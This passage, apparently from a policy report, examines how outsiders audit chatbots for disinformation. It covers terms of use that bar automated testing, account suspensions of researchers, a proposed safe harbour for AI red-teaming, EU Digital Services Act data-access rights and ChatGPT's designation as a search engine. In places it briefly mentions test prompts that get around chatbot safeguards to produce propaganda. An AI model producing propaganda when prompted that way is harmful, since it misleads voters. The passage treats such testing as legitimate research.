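A provider that wanted to let in a disinformation auditor could reuse much of the setup from these pilots, including the secure workspace and the redaction rules. It would have to add search logs, ranking rules and a way to query users' conversations.

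### What access by consent does to independence

Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially. METR accepts no payment for its assessments, though companies have given it access and free use of their models. Transluce also takes no payment for its pilot, but OpenAI covers the computing costs. Goodfire's position is less clear. Mowshowitz thinks its work looks a lot like a contractor's, and cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

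Even the unpaid evaluators depend on the company for future access, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with it. Hartmann and colleagues cite a related worry, audit capture, in which companies use their market power to influence their auditors.

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic is some evidence against this worry. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, and NPR reports that these conclusions raised concerns in the field about how close the top companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own. But this was one assessment at one company, published while the public was watching closely, so it doesn't show how a company would treat a critical evaluator once attention had moved on.

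Evidence from inside the company is also harder for others to check. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Anyone can rerun published questions on a chatbot, even if the service has changed since, but only the company can let someone rerun an analysis of its private logs. An auditor with inside access should therefore also publish any black-box tests that would reveal the same problem, so outsiders can check whether it comes back.

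The main weakness of access by consent, for disinformation audits, is that the company chooses the subject. An honest, expert evaluator that is free to publish can still never examine propaganda because no company invited it to, and the companies with the worst problems have the least reason to invite anyone. An auditor who suspects that a chatbot's search favours state outlets needs a way to see the logs even when the provider doesn't want to share them. The Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal route to some internal data from designated services, while the AI Act gives regulators access to models.

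## Can a company stop outsiders from testing its chatbot?

A company can't easily stop someone from typing a few dozen questions into its chatbot and publishing the answers, but it can make larger tests slow and legally risky. Auditors usually have to accept the company's terms of use, even if they want only the answers any user can get. If the company thinks an auditor broke those terms, it can close the account or, in principle, sue. EU law gives some researchers a right to collect what the largest services show the public, whatever the terms say, but it is unclear whether that right covers a chatbot's answers.

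### What the terms forbid

OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover individual users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, prohibit "Automatically or programmatically extracting data or Output". They also prohibit getting around rate limits and "bypassing any protective measures or safety mitigations".

A European newsroom that typed in NPR's 30 questions by hand would break none of these rules. NewsGuard's malicious prompts are riskier because some include instructions for getting around safeguards. The first rule seems to forbid software that submits prompts to the chatbot's web page and saves the answers, which is what Stanusch and colleagues used.

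Testing by hand limits what an auditor can find. At two minutes per answer, collecting the 1,080 answers needed to confirm a seven-point rise in propaganda citations would take 36 hours. Confirming a two-point rise would take 400 hours.

Auditors can automate their tests through the developer interface (API). OpenAI's *Business Terms* forbid customers to extract data "other than as permitted through the APIs". Such rules push auditors to run large tests through the API rather than the app, yet Anthropic and Meta have both objected to audits that used an API. A provider that bars automated tests of its app has weak grounds for that objection.

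OpenAI's terms also require "accurate and complete information" from anyone who registers. An auditor who registers as several invented people to see whether ChatGPT answers them differently could break that rule.

Social media companies have similar rules. When the European Commission investigated X, the platform's terms banned "crawling or scraping the Services in any form, for any purpose" without X's written consent. Scraping means using software to copy what a website displays.

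### Closed accounts and lawsuits

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and the image generator Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney did so most often. Without warning or explanation, it repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its images copied existing work. Replacing the accounts cost hundreds of dollars, and Midjourney also blocked credit cards and email addresses.

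The researchers drew their evidence from informal conversations with colleagues and withheld most details to protect the people involved. The evidence shows that suspensions happen but not how often. It also leaves out anyone who never started a project for fear of losing an account.

That fear probably affects which chatbots get tested. Longpre and colleagues found that most independent testing focused on Meta's Llama models, which researchers can download and run themselves, and on OpenAI's models, partly because OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. A company that readily bans testers may therefore have fewer published failures than one that tolerates testing.

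OpenAI's European terms offer some protection. The company promises to act "reasonably and objectively" when it suspends someone, and users can appeal. However, an auditor who loses an account a week before an election may not get it back in time.

A company could also sue for breach of contract. In the United States, it could try suing under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which covers unauthorised access to a computer, or the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which covers circumventing technical locks on copyrighted works. It is unsettled how either law applies to someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

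When the *New York Times* sued OpenAI over copyright, OpenAI alleged in court that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. OpenAI was defending itself against a large opponent, so this is weak evidence that it would sue a university team. *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) describes X as a leader in suing researchers over data access, and adds that Facebook threatened AlgorithmWatch in 2021. For people who test chatbots, account suspension is probably a more realistic threat than a lawsuit, because it takes the company almost no effort or money.

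### A promise not to punish testers

Longpre and colleagues propose that AI companies adopt a safe harbour, a promise not to punish testers who act in good faith. The legal part of this promise commits the company to not suing, treating the research as authorised access, and waiving any terms that would forbid it. The technical part commits the company to making reasonable efforts not to penalise testers' accounts, to review suspensions openly, and to restore accounts it closed by mistake. The company also agrees not to restrict research on the grounds that the findings might hurt its interests.

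In return, testers must respect users' privacy, avoid disrupting the service and report flaws promptly. They must also keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

The 90-day rule comes from computer security, where early publication can help attackers. It suits an audit that finds a new way to make a chatbot write propaganda, but the wait is too long for election audits. An auditor who found in early October that a chatbot was giving out a wrong registration deadline would have to wait until January to describe the error in detail. A safe harbour for disinformation audits would need a much shorter period for false answers that users are already seeing.

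Companies worry that propagandists would call themselves researchers. The concern is serious because some already do, including the operators behind the sham International Burke Institute.

Longpre and colleagues reply that the protection should depend on what people do, which a court can check afterwards. It would cover a tester who reported the results to the company and harmed nobody, but not an operator who posted the propaganda, whatever organization they claimed to represent. The company could still act against anyone who broke the law.

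That reply works well for lawsuits, which come after the testing, but less well for suspensions, because a company that sees an account requesting hundreds of fake news stories has to decide quickly whether to block it. Longpre and colleagues accept that the main difficulty is telling testers from malicious users, and offer two solutions. The company could let universities or non-profits approve testers in advance, with each organisation answerable for misuse through its own access keys. Or it could suspend first and offer a fair appeal.

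Advance approval would make a fake institute much less useful to a propagandist, but the company could still choose friendly partners and leave out its critics. Appeals avoid that problem but interrupt the test. A company could use both, so that approved testers would rarely be suspended and others could still appeal.

A safe harbour also depends on who decides what counts as good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both had safe harbours for security research but kept "final and sole discretion" to decide this themselves. Testers can't put much trust in a promise that the company can withdraw by deciding they acted in bad faith. A company also can't protect anyone from criminal prosecution. The US Department of Justice said in 2022 that prosecutors should not charge good-faith security researchers, but that policy doesn't clearly cover testing whether a chatbot will write propaganda.

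OpenAI was the first to move towards the proposal. After reading an early draft, it extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research". The second phrase might cover a university team that tests for propaganda, but probably not a newsroom. The other safe harbours that Longpre and colleagues reviewed were mostly limited to traditional security problems, such as account break-ins, and excluded attempts to make a model produce misinformation.

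*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 follow-up by Longpre and others, calls for a standard form for reporting flaws and a shared system for sending each report to every company it concerns. This would help disinformation audits, because a request that gets past one model's safeguards may work on others.

### The right to publicly accessible data

Companies usually offer safe harbours voluntarily, but researchers in Europe can also rely on Article 40(12) of the Digital Services Act. It requires designated services to give researchers access "without undue delay" to data that is publicly accessible in their online interface. Researchers apply directly to the company and don't need a regulator's approval first. Article 40(4) sets out a separate procedure for data that is not public.

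The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) list the conditions for access to data. Researchers must be independent from commercial interests, disclose their funding and be able to protect personal data. They must need the data for their project, ask for no more than is proportionate, and use it only for research that helps to detect or understand systemic risks in the EU.

University teams and campaign groups such as AlgorithmWatch should be able to meet these conditions. NewsGuard might not, because it sells data and testing to AI companies. Newsrooms are harder to classify, since the law doesn't define "researcher" and many newsrooms are businesses.

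Companies have often resisted. In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had failed to give researchers adequate access. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million for three breaches of the DSA. Of that, €40 million was for breaching Article 40(12), and the rest was for breaches concerning X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements.

The reasoning became public in January 2026, when the Republican-led US House Judiciary Committee released a partly redacted copy of the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025). The Commission later published the decision, according to MLex's *X’s EU digital services law fine decision published*.

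| Issue | What X did | What the Commission decided |
|---|---|---|
| Price | Charged $5,000 a month for the second-largest package | Charging researchers with no free alternative broke the law |
| Eligibility | Set conditions on researchers' location and affiliation | Researchers can be outside the EU and need no institution |
| Delay | Approved no applications for the first five months | X had no proper process and caused undue delay |
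| Volume | Allowed 1 million posts a month, a tenth of its old academic limit | Researchers must get the amount their project needs, without undue delay |
| Duration | Limited how long access lasted | The limits did not break the law by themselves |
| Scraping | Banned it without written consent | X can't impose this ban on eligible researchers |

The $5,000 package mattered because the $100 one covered only 10,000 posts a month, while users posted several hundred million a day. After X introduced these prices in 2023, researchers cancelled or stopped more than a hundred documented projects. Some later regained access, but they couldn't recover all the data, because disinformation and fake accounts often disappear within weeks.

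X also read the word "solely" strictly. Marsh and Seiling give the example of an American who wants to study influence operations against elections in several countries, some of them in the EU. X would have rejected the project because it wasn't exclusively about Europe. The Commission decided that "solely" limits how researchers use the data, and that comparisons with other countries are allowed if they help explain risks in the EU. This should help chatbot auditors, who often compare answers across countries and languages.

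By May 2024, X had accepted only 4.7% of researchers' applications. It told the Commission that three employees were working on them part-time. One approved researcher first asked about a larger allowance on 3 March 2024, and X seems not to have decided by 26 September.

The European Commission rejected X's argument that researchers who want to scrape its platform could ask for permission. It reasoned that the law already gives eligible researchers the right to scrape, so making them wait for permission is an undue delay. X can still use technical checks to find and block scrapers who aren't eligible, so a researcher who starts without asking may be blocked and then have to prove eligibility.

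The Commission's other reason for protecting scraping was that automated access lets researchers probe a platform's systems and observe "how they react to specific stimuli". It was describing X's recommendation and advertising systems, but the description also fits a chatbot audit well.

### Enforcing the right against X

In July 2026 the European Commission accepted X's plan to fix these problems (*Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act*, 2026). X promised free access, faster screening and terms that no longer forbid eligible researchers to scrape public data. It has until January 2027 to carry out the plan and must then submit an external audit.

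The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had considered the plan insufficient. Bekavac and Palmieri (2026), in *What X's Corrected Action Under the DSA Fixes on Data Access*, point out that X promised only to remove a contractual ban and did not promise to refrain from blocking researchers' software.

There is reason to doubt that X will be generous with data access. *X's Data Access Remedies Are a Win for Researchers* (Samuel, 2026) cites a tracker to which researchers send their correspondence with platforms. X had not given direct access to any applicant in the tracker. The tracker depends on volunteers, and people with complaints may be more likely to contribute, but its results are consistent with the 4.7% acceptance rate.

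X has also asked the EU's General Court to annul the Commission's decision. If X wins, the court could overturn the Commission's reading of Article 40(12) along with the fine. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research has asked to intervene in the case so that researchers have a say.

Researchers can challenge a platform's refusal in court without waiting for the Commission, which doesn't rule on individual refusals. In February 2026 Berlin's higher regional court ordered X to give Democracy Reporting International access to public posts for research on the Hungarian election, with no limit on volume. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026), written by the group's staff and lawyers, describes the case. The court held that Article 40(12) gives researchers a right they can enforce themselves, and that they can sue where they are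 based rather than in Ireland, where X has its European headquarters. It also rejected X's claims that only individuals can be researchers and that an "activist organization" doesn't qualify.

This matters for chatbot auditors because ChatGPT's European provider is also an Irish company, and few researchers could afford a lawsuit in Dublin. But other German courts don't have to follow the ruling, and courts elsewhere in the EU may disagree with it. Researchers also have to act fast, because German courts usually expect a request for an urgent order within one or two months. Democracy Reporting International lost an earlier case against X because it waited too long to ask for one.

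### Is a private answer "publicly accessible"?

Article 40(12) will apply to ChatGPT from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers will then have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on its interface. The law doesn't define "publicly accessible". A post on X is usually visible to anyone, but a ChatGPT answer appears on one person's screen.

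On a narrow reading, Article 40(12) covers only material that strangers can see, such as conversations that users have shared through a public link. The DSA gives this reading some support, because it defines "dissemination to the public" as making information available to a potentially unlimited number of people, and an answer in a private chat has only one reader. If this reading is right, the article will be of little use to people who test ChatGPT.

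On a broad reading, a chatbot's answer is publicly accessible if any member of the public could get it. Anyone can open ChatGPT and ask who shelled a Ukrainian monastery, so the answers to an auditor's own questions would count, but other people's conversations would not.

The legal scholar Daphne Keller argues for a broad reading of "publicly accessible" in Verfassungsblog's *The Stakes of “Publicly Accessible”* (2025), although she doesn't discuss chatbots. She argues that the phrase ordinarily means information that the public can access, and that a platform shouldn't be able to withdraw public posts from research by requiring a login that anyone can create. She also warns against equating the phrase with "dissemination to the public", because the DSA mostly uses that term to decide which companies it covers. Bekavac and Palmieri want the phrase to include everything a platform recommends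 to its users, even though each user sees a different feed.

The broad reading seems stronger, mainly because Article 40(12) applies to search engines as well as platforms. A search engine, like a chatbot, puts together its response for one person at a time. If pages of search results did not count as publicly accessible, the article would cover very little of what search engines do. The Commission has designated ChatGPT as a search engine.

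OpenAI could reply that a search results page points to material that is already public, whereas ChatGPT writes something new and may use details it has stored about the user. An auditor can avoid the stored details by using a new account. The argument that ChatGPT writes something new is harder to answer, and a court might accept it.

OpenAI could also object to the cost, because generating a chatbot's answer takes much more computing power than copying an existing post. Keller would settle most hard cases by asking whether a project's demands are proportionate, rather than by narrowing the definition. By that test, 1,080 questions about propaganda citations should be easy to justify, but an auditor who wanted 150,000 answers would have to explain why a smaller sample wouldn't do.

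If the broad reading prevails, OpenAI probably couldn't enforce its ban on automated extraction against an eligible researcher studying risks to EU elections. The Commission has already rejected a similar ban at X. But the right might not cover getting around safeguards, because an answer that appears only after someone defeats a filter is arguably not accessible to the public. In that case, auditors who pose as propagandists would still depend on a safe harbour.

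OpenAI might prefer to offer researchers a special interface, as Meta and TikTok do. Bekavac and Palmieri tested those interfaces during the 2024 US and 2025 German elections. They recorded what Instagram and TikTok showed to test accounts, then looked for the same posts through the interfaces. Meta's interface excluded 49% of the Instagram posts because the accounts that posted them had too few followers. TikTok's interface provided 32 of the 186 pieces of data that its website sends to a user's browser, and left out labels that show how TikTok had moderated a post.

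A research interface for ChatGPT could have similar gaps. It might omit web search, for example, or the notices that send voters to official sites. Auditors would still need to scrape some answers from the ordinary app to check for these gaps.

Even the broad reading would not let outsiders see what other users ask or how ChatGPT ranks its sources, and it would not help anyone test a chatbot that the Commission has not designated.

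### Pressure from the US government

Some of the strongest pressure on auditors comes from the US government. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X's case against the fine, according to ABC News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (2026). Brett Shumate, an assistant attorney general, accused the Commission of "regulatory overreach" against American companies outside its jurisdiction. A Commission spokesperson replied that the EU has a sovereign right to make laws to protect its citizens, and that it had "a solid case".

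The Trump administration and its allies in Congress regard the DSA as a system of censorship. They worry that a European regulator can threaten an American platform with large fines over vaguely defined risks to "civic discourse", and that the platform may respond by removing lawful speech, including Americans' speech. Researchers who document those risks give the regulator evidence.

This is a more serious criticism of the DSA's rules on reducing risk than of Article 40(12), which doesn't require anyone to remove anything. X was already selling equivalent access to anyone who could pay $5,000 a month. Researchers' findings can lead to enforcement, but they can also show that a supposed risk is small, as some of the persuasion studies did.

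Some of the pressure targets individuals. Alvarado Rincón and colleagues report that the House judiciary committee published documents naming European disinformation researchers, including people linked to Democracy Reporting International. In December 2025 the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, a former EU commissioner who had championed the DSA, and the leaders of HateAid, a German group that supports victims of online abuse. The Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, accused the five of leading efforts to coerce American platforms into suppressing American viewpoints. HateAid's leaders called the ban an act of repression meant to silence critics.

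A visa ban can deter researchers who have family, funders or conferences in the United States, although it doesn't stop anyone in Berlin from testing a chatbot. Foreign researchers who live in the United States have more to lose.

NewsGuard audits chatbots, but its dispute with the Federal Trade Commission is about its ratings of news sites. The agency allowed two large advertising groups to merge on the condition that the merged company restrict its use of such ratings. The agency says it wants to prevent advertising firms from colluding to withhold money from outlets because of their politics. NewsGuard says it lost business because of the restriction and that the agency is punishing it for protected speech.

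A competition agency can legitimately act to prevent collusion, but an advertiser that independently buys a rating and acts on it isn't colluding, so the agency needs evidence of coordination to justify restricting the rater. Even if NewsGuard wins, it will have spent money on lawyers that it could have spent on audits. A university team or small non-profit in the same position might drop the work instead.

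## Does the Digital Services Act cover chatbots?

The DSA covers ChatGPT at least when it searches the web. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it as a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot subject to the law's strictest duties. It is still unclear whether those duties also apply when ChatGPT answers without searching, and most other chatbots are not subject to them.

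The EU wrote the DSA for companies that carry other people's content, such as social networks that show users' posts and search engines that list other people's pages. Mast (2026), in *Neue EU-Regulierung für ChatGPT wirft Fragen auf*, points out that even ordinary search engines are a special case under the law. Chatbots fit it even less well because they compose their own text.

### Is ChatGPT a search engine?

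Article 3(j) of the DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search "in principle, all websites" with a query on any subject, and returns results "in any format". The table applies each part of the definition to ChatGPT.

| Part of the definition | When ChatGPT searches the web | When it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediary service | Disputed | Disputed |
| Queries on any subject | Yes | Yes |
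| Searches of, in principle, all websites | Yes, apart from sites that opt out | Only if using trained knowledge counts as searching |
| Results in any format | Yes | Arguably |

*Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that a service should be judged by what it does for its users. Someone who asks ChatGPT who is standing in a local election wants the same thing as someone who types the question into Google. Google and Bing now put AI-written answers above their links, and they are still search engines. Websites can opt out of both ChatGPT's search and Google's, and Google indexes only a fraction of the web. The words "in principle" in the Act's definition of a search engine allow for such gaps.

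Mast notes that the wording "in any format" supports this reading because it doesn't limit a search engine to a list of links. Recital 119 of the AI Act also helps. It describes a chatbot that searches the web, combines the results with its existing knowledge and generates a single answer, and treats this as one way to provide a search engine. But a recital explains a law without creating duties, and this one belongs to a different law that the EU passed two years later. A court interpreting the DSA could consider it but wouldn't have to follow it.

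The argument that a chatbot is a search engine is much weaker when the chatbot answers without searching the web. Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and a trained model can't reach a page published after its training. Lorente and Gardhouse reason that training compresses much of the internet into the model, so drawing on that knowledge resembles looking something up in an index. But by that reasoning, an online encyclopedia would also be a search engine if its editors had read widely enough.

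### Whose content is it?

A search engine must also be an "intermediary service" under the DSA, but the DSA never specifies which of the three kinds it is. The three kinds are services that transmit data, services that store temporary copies to speed up transmission, and hosts, which store information that users provide.

Lorente and Gardhouse think that search engines are hosts. They cite Hacker and colleagues' objection that a generative model can't be a host because the user only requests the text and the model produces it. Lorente and Gardhouse reply that ChatGPT hosts its users' prompts, since it stores them so that conversations can continue. This argument seems strained, since it would make almost any website with user accounts a host. However, Google Search fits the three categories little better, and the Commission still designated it in 2023.

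*EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI’s ChatGPT Under the DSA. What Does That Mean*, in Tech Policy Press, reports a broader doubt from the legal scholar Joan Barata, who argued that only some of ChatGPT's features are strictly search. Barata wanted to separate tools that help people search from tools that deliver elaborate answers. The distinction is reasonable, but hard to apply when Google does both on the same page.

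The Commission could have called ChatGPT a platform instead. Platforms generally aren't liable for illegal content that users upload until they know about it. Stan (2026) argues in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that this label would have implied that a chatbot's answers are other people's content, which could have shielded OpenAI from liability.

Custom GPTs do look like a platform. They are versions of ChatGPT with extra instructions and files, which paying users can build and publish for other users to find. A propagandist could build one that argues a government's line and publish it under a neutral name. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that custom GPTs meet the definition of a platform and that OpenAI should assess their risks too. There are no public figures for how many Europeans use them.

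No court had interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI by February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026). But a 2025 ruling by the EU's General Court suggests that a service can fall under the DSA for some of what it does and not for the rest. The case concerned Zalando, a fashion retailer that sells its own goods alongside other merchants'. The court held that Zalando was a platform only for the other merchants' goods. It still let the Commission count all of Zalando's customers towards the threshold, because Zalando couldn't show which of them had seen only its own goods.

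### The Commission's decision

OpenAI declared that ChatGPT's search feature had 159.1 million average monthly users in the EU, about three and a half times the threshold of 45 million. That is more than Bing's 119 million but far fewer than Google Search's 364 million, according to PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026). The companies report these figures themselves, and the Commission doesn't vouch for how they count. PYMNTS reported that a spokesperson confirmed OpenAI's figure excludes people who never use the search feature.

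The decision took longer than planned. The Commission began its assessment in October 2025, after OpenAI reported 120.4 million users. In February 2026 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission aimed to finish by the end of March, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a ‘Very Large Online Platform’*.

The European Commission's public explanation is only a few sentences long. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as an AI system that responds to prompts, "including by searching the web", and concludes that it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. Under the designation, the Commission can investigate how the service works and, where applicable, "any related system". Mast noted two days later that the Commission had not published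 the decision itself, which might explain more precisely what the designation covers.

The new duties apply from January 2027, the date given in the Commission's release. That date fits the four months that companies get after the Commission notifies them. In early coverage, MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026) gave the end of November, and PPC Land gave the end of December.

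### What OpenAI must assess and fix

Article 34 requires the provider of a designated service to assess the systemic risks arising from the service's design, how it works and how people use it. The provider must do this every year and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. In *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, Slaughter and May expects the pre-launch assessments to be harder for AI companies than for older services, because AI companies' models and features change quickly. A new model could change how often ChatGPT repeats false claims, but it is unclear whether every new model would require a new assessment.

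The article lists four groups of risks:

- the spread of illegal content
- harm to fundamental rights, including media pluralism
- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security
- harm to public health, minors and people's well-being, and gender-based violence

Article 34 covers disinformation when it could cause one of the listed harms, even though most disinformation is legal and isn't a separate item on the list. For example, a wrong voter registration deadline is a risk to elections, and a false claim about vaccines is a risk to public health. Some propaganda also falls under the first group, illegal content. A chatbot that passes on material from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik may be spreading such content, because EU sanctions have banned their distribution since 2022.

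Article 34 requires providers to consider whether people deliberately manipulate their service, which would include planting pages for a chatbot to find. They must also consider regional and linguistic differences, so an assessment that tested ChatGPT only in English would be incomplete, especially since several audits found more failures in other languages.

Providers must take into account how severe and how probable each risk is. Suppose 1% of ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users each asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9% of the answers could have led someone to lose their vote, which is the rate Gardner found across seven products before the US midterms. About 94,000 people would then have received such an answer. The true European figures could be very different, and only OpenAI can find out how many users ask such questions. Mast argues that the assessment should look at how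 people in the EU use ChatGPT as well as at laboratory tests.

Article 35 requires providers to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. Its examples include changing the service's design, testing its algorithms and marking deepfakes. Providers must also consider how each measure affects fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. OpenAI could reduce election risks by showing official voting information or changing how it ranks sources. Article 35 does not require it to suppress lawful opinions.

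The Commission's 2024 guidelines on elections recommend that designated services with generative AI base election answers on reliable sources where possible, warn users about possible errors and test their systems for misuse. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that takes a different approach should be able to show that it works equally well.

The main weakness of both articles is that the provider writes its own assessment, and neither article sets a maximum error rate. The European Commission can challenge an assessment. On 3 December 2026, it preliminarily found that Meta had not properly assessed or reduced the risk of scam advertisements, including ones with AI-generated images of public figures (*Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual reports. Meta can still contest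 these findings, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

The Commission suggested that Meta use "the best available evidence and scientific information" on scammers' tactics. If the Commission expects the same of chatbot providers, OpenAI will find it hard to ignore published audits of ChatGPT's answers. An auditor who finds that ChatGPT often cites Russian state outlets could then point to that finding if next year's assessment doesn't mention it.

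Enforcement is too slow to protect a particular election. The Commission opened its case against the shopping platform Temu in October 2024 and fined it 19 months later, in May 2026. If it opened a case against OpenAI in January 2027 and moved at the same speed, the decision would come in August 2028, more than a year after France's presidential election in spring 2027.

### The Code of Conduct on Disinformation

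The Code of Conduct on Disinformation gives companies a way to show that they are reducing these risks. It began in 2018 as a voluntary code of practice and became an official code of conduct under the DSA in July 2025. Article 35 of the DSA lists taking part in such codes as one possible way to reduce risks.

Companies can still refuse to join the code, and those that do join choose which commitments to accept. X left in 2023. But the DSA's preamble says that the Commission may take an unexplained refusal into account when it decides whether a company has broken the law. The preamble also says that joining doesn't prove compliance. Once a designated service accepts a commitment, the yearly audits check whether the service has kept it.

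Most of the code deals with problems on social media, such as fake accounts and advertising that funds disinformation. One commitment requires companies that spread AI-generated content through their services to have policies against manipulative uses, but it barely addresses how accurate a chatbot's answers should be.

The fact-checking commitments would probably do more for chatbots, because Wack and colleagues found that models are more likely to reject a false story once a fact-checker has addressed it. But Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would not take on those commitments.

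### AI inside Google, Bing and X

A chatbot doesn't need its own designation if it is part of a service that already has one. The Commission took this position in October 2025, saying that large AI models could fall under the DSA if another service integrates them, according to Agence Europe's *With its 120 million monthly users, ChatGPT could be included in platforms*.

Google's AI Overviews are the simplest case, because they appear on the results page of Google Search. Google's yearly assessment should cover their errors and their effect on news sites. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch is using the DSA's procedure for vetted researchers to investigate whether the summaries harm media pluralism by taking clicks from news sites.

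The Commission has put more pressure on Microsoft. In March 2024 it asked Google Search, Bing and six platforms about the risks of generative AI. In May it sent Microsoft a binding request for internal documents about Copilot and Bing's image generator, because it was concerned about false answers and deepfakes that could mislead voters. Stanusch and colleagues found signs that Microsoft introduced a filter for election questions in Copilot that month. The Commission's request or the approaching European election may have prompted this.

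A request for information is only an early step. PPC Land's summary of enforcement up to August 2026 mentions cases against X, Temu, AliExpress, Meta and TikTok, but none about Copilot or AI Overviews.

The Commission opened a formal investigation into Grok, the chatbot on X, on 26 January 2026. The investigation followed a scandal in which users got Grok to produce sexualised images of real people, including children. The Commission is examining whether X assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to the platform. It is also looking at X's recommender systems, which choose the posts that users see.

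The investigation was still open in early December, when *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reported that none of X's three annual risk reports had assessed Grok. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between Grok and X and concluded that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so X should have assessed it. If the Commission agrees, other companies will find it harder to leave an integrated chatbot out of their reports.

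Vergnolle also argues that if the Commission can't enforce the law over images of child abuse, it has little hope of enforcing it over disinformation. The comparison is fair, because the Grok images were clearly illegal. In a case about false answers, the Commission would have to show a risk to something like an election, and the provider could reply that the chatbot's answers were lawful opinions.

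### Chat without search

Stan cites a Politico report that the designation may not cover most ChatGPT conversations. A request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the DSA, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not.

Earlier designations give this narrow reading some support. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messages. PPC Land reports that the Commission designated WhatsApp because Channels, its public broadcast feature, had 51.7 million users.

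But WhatsApp's users have to open a channel to see its posts, whereas ChatGPT can run a search in the middle of a conversation without being asked. Lorente and Gardhouse say 46% of prompts trigger a search, but the article they cite appears from its title to be about company culture, so the figure needs a better source. Whatever the true share, a user could move in and out of the DSA's protection several times in one conversation without noticing.

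The narrow reading would also exclude some of the riskiest uses. Suzgun and colleagues found that models got far more questions about US and Canadian news wrong without search, so the law would not cover the less accurate answers. OpenAI could also reduce its duties by making ChatGPT search less often. And a propagandist who asks ChatGPT to forge a leaked document or write fake posts usually doesn't need a web search.

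Vermeulen and Lemoine see a case for treating the chat function as a "related system". OpenAI would then have to assess its risks even if the designation covered only search. This seems the better reading, because the same model, instructions and filters can shape both search and chat answers. The Commission's decision on Grok may help to settle what "related system" means.

### Smaller chatbots and downloadable models

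Mast expects the Commission to designate more chatbots with search functions as they pass the user threshold. Chatbots below that threshold don't have to assess systemic risks under Article 34, however badly they perform. Inflection's Pi, which did badly in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, almost certainly has far too few European users to qualify. A company that doesn't regard its chatbot as a search engine may also never publish the user figures that would show that the chatbot had passed the threshold.

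The DSA is less likely to cover models that companies offer to developers. If a local newspaper builds an election chatbot on an OpenAI model, its readers aren't using ChatGPT, so OpenAI's designation probably doesn't cover the answers they get. The newspaper runs the service but is far too small to be designated. If a designated service such as Bing uses another company's model, it must assess the resulting risks, though it may know little about how that company trained the model.

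Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can leave the Commission with no service to designate. If someone runs such a model on their own computer to write propaganda, no provider has to assess the risk. Articles 34 and 35 become relevant only if the propaganda reaches a designated service, and they apply to that service rather than to the model's developer.

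## What do the yearly audits under the Digital Services Act check?

Each year an outside firm checks whether the provider of a designated service has met its duties under the DSA, including those to assess and reduce systemic risks. The firm has a legal right to see almost everything that independent chatbot testers can't. In the audits published so far, though, firms have mostly checked procedures and documents and done much less testing of what users see.

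### Who chooses the auditor, and what the auditor can see

Article 37 of the DSA requires the provider to choose and pay its own auditor. The auditing firm can't have sold the provider other services, such as consulting, in the previous twelve months. Its fee can't depend on the result, and it can't work for the same provider for more than ten years in a row (Zornetta, 2026, *Beyond Self-Reporting*). The firm needs expertise in risk management and in the technology, but subcontractors can supply some of it. A firm that audits a company's accounts may also audit its compliance with the DSA.

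The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets the detailed rules for these audits. The provider must give the auditor all the data needed for the audit, including personal data, and access to its computer systems, test environments, staff, premises and subcontractors. An auditor of ChatGPT could therefore demand the search logs and source-ranking rules that a newsroom or university team cannot get. The provider may not influence the auditor's methods or choice of samples.

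Before the audit starts, the provider also gives the auditor a description of its internal controls (the checks it runs on its own compliance) and the benchmarks it uses to judge whether it complies.

### How the auditor reaches an opinion

The auditor gives one of three conclusions on each duty. "Positive" means the provider complied. "Positive with comments" means it complied, but the auditor suggests improvements or has remarks about the benchmarks. "Negative" means it did not comply, and a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The auditor needs a high but not absolute level of confidence in each conclusion, and must explain any case where it can't reach one.

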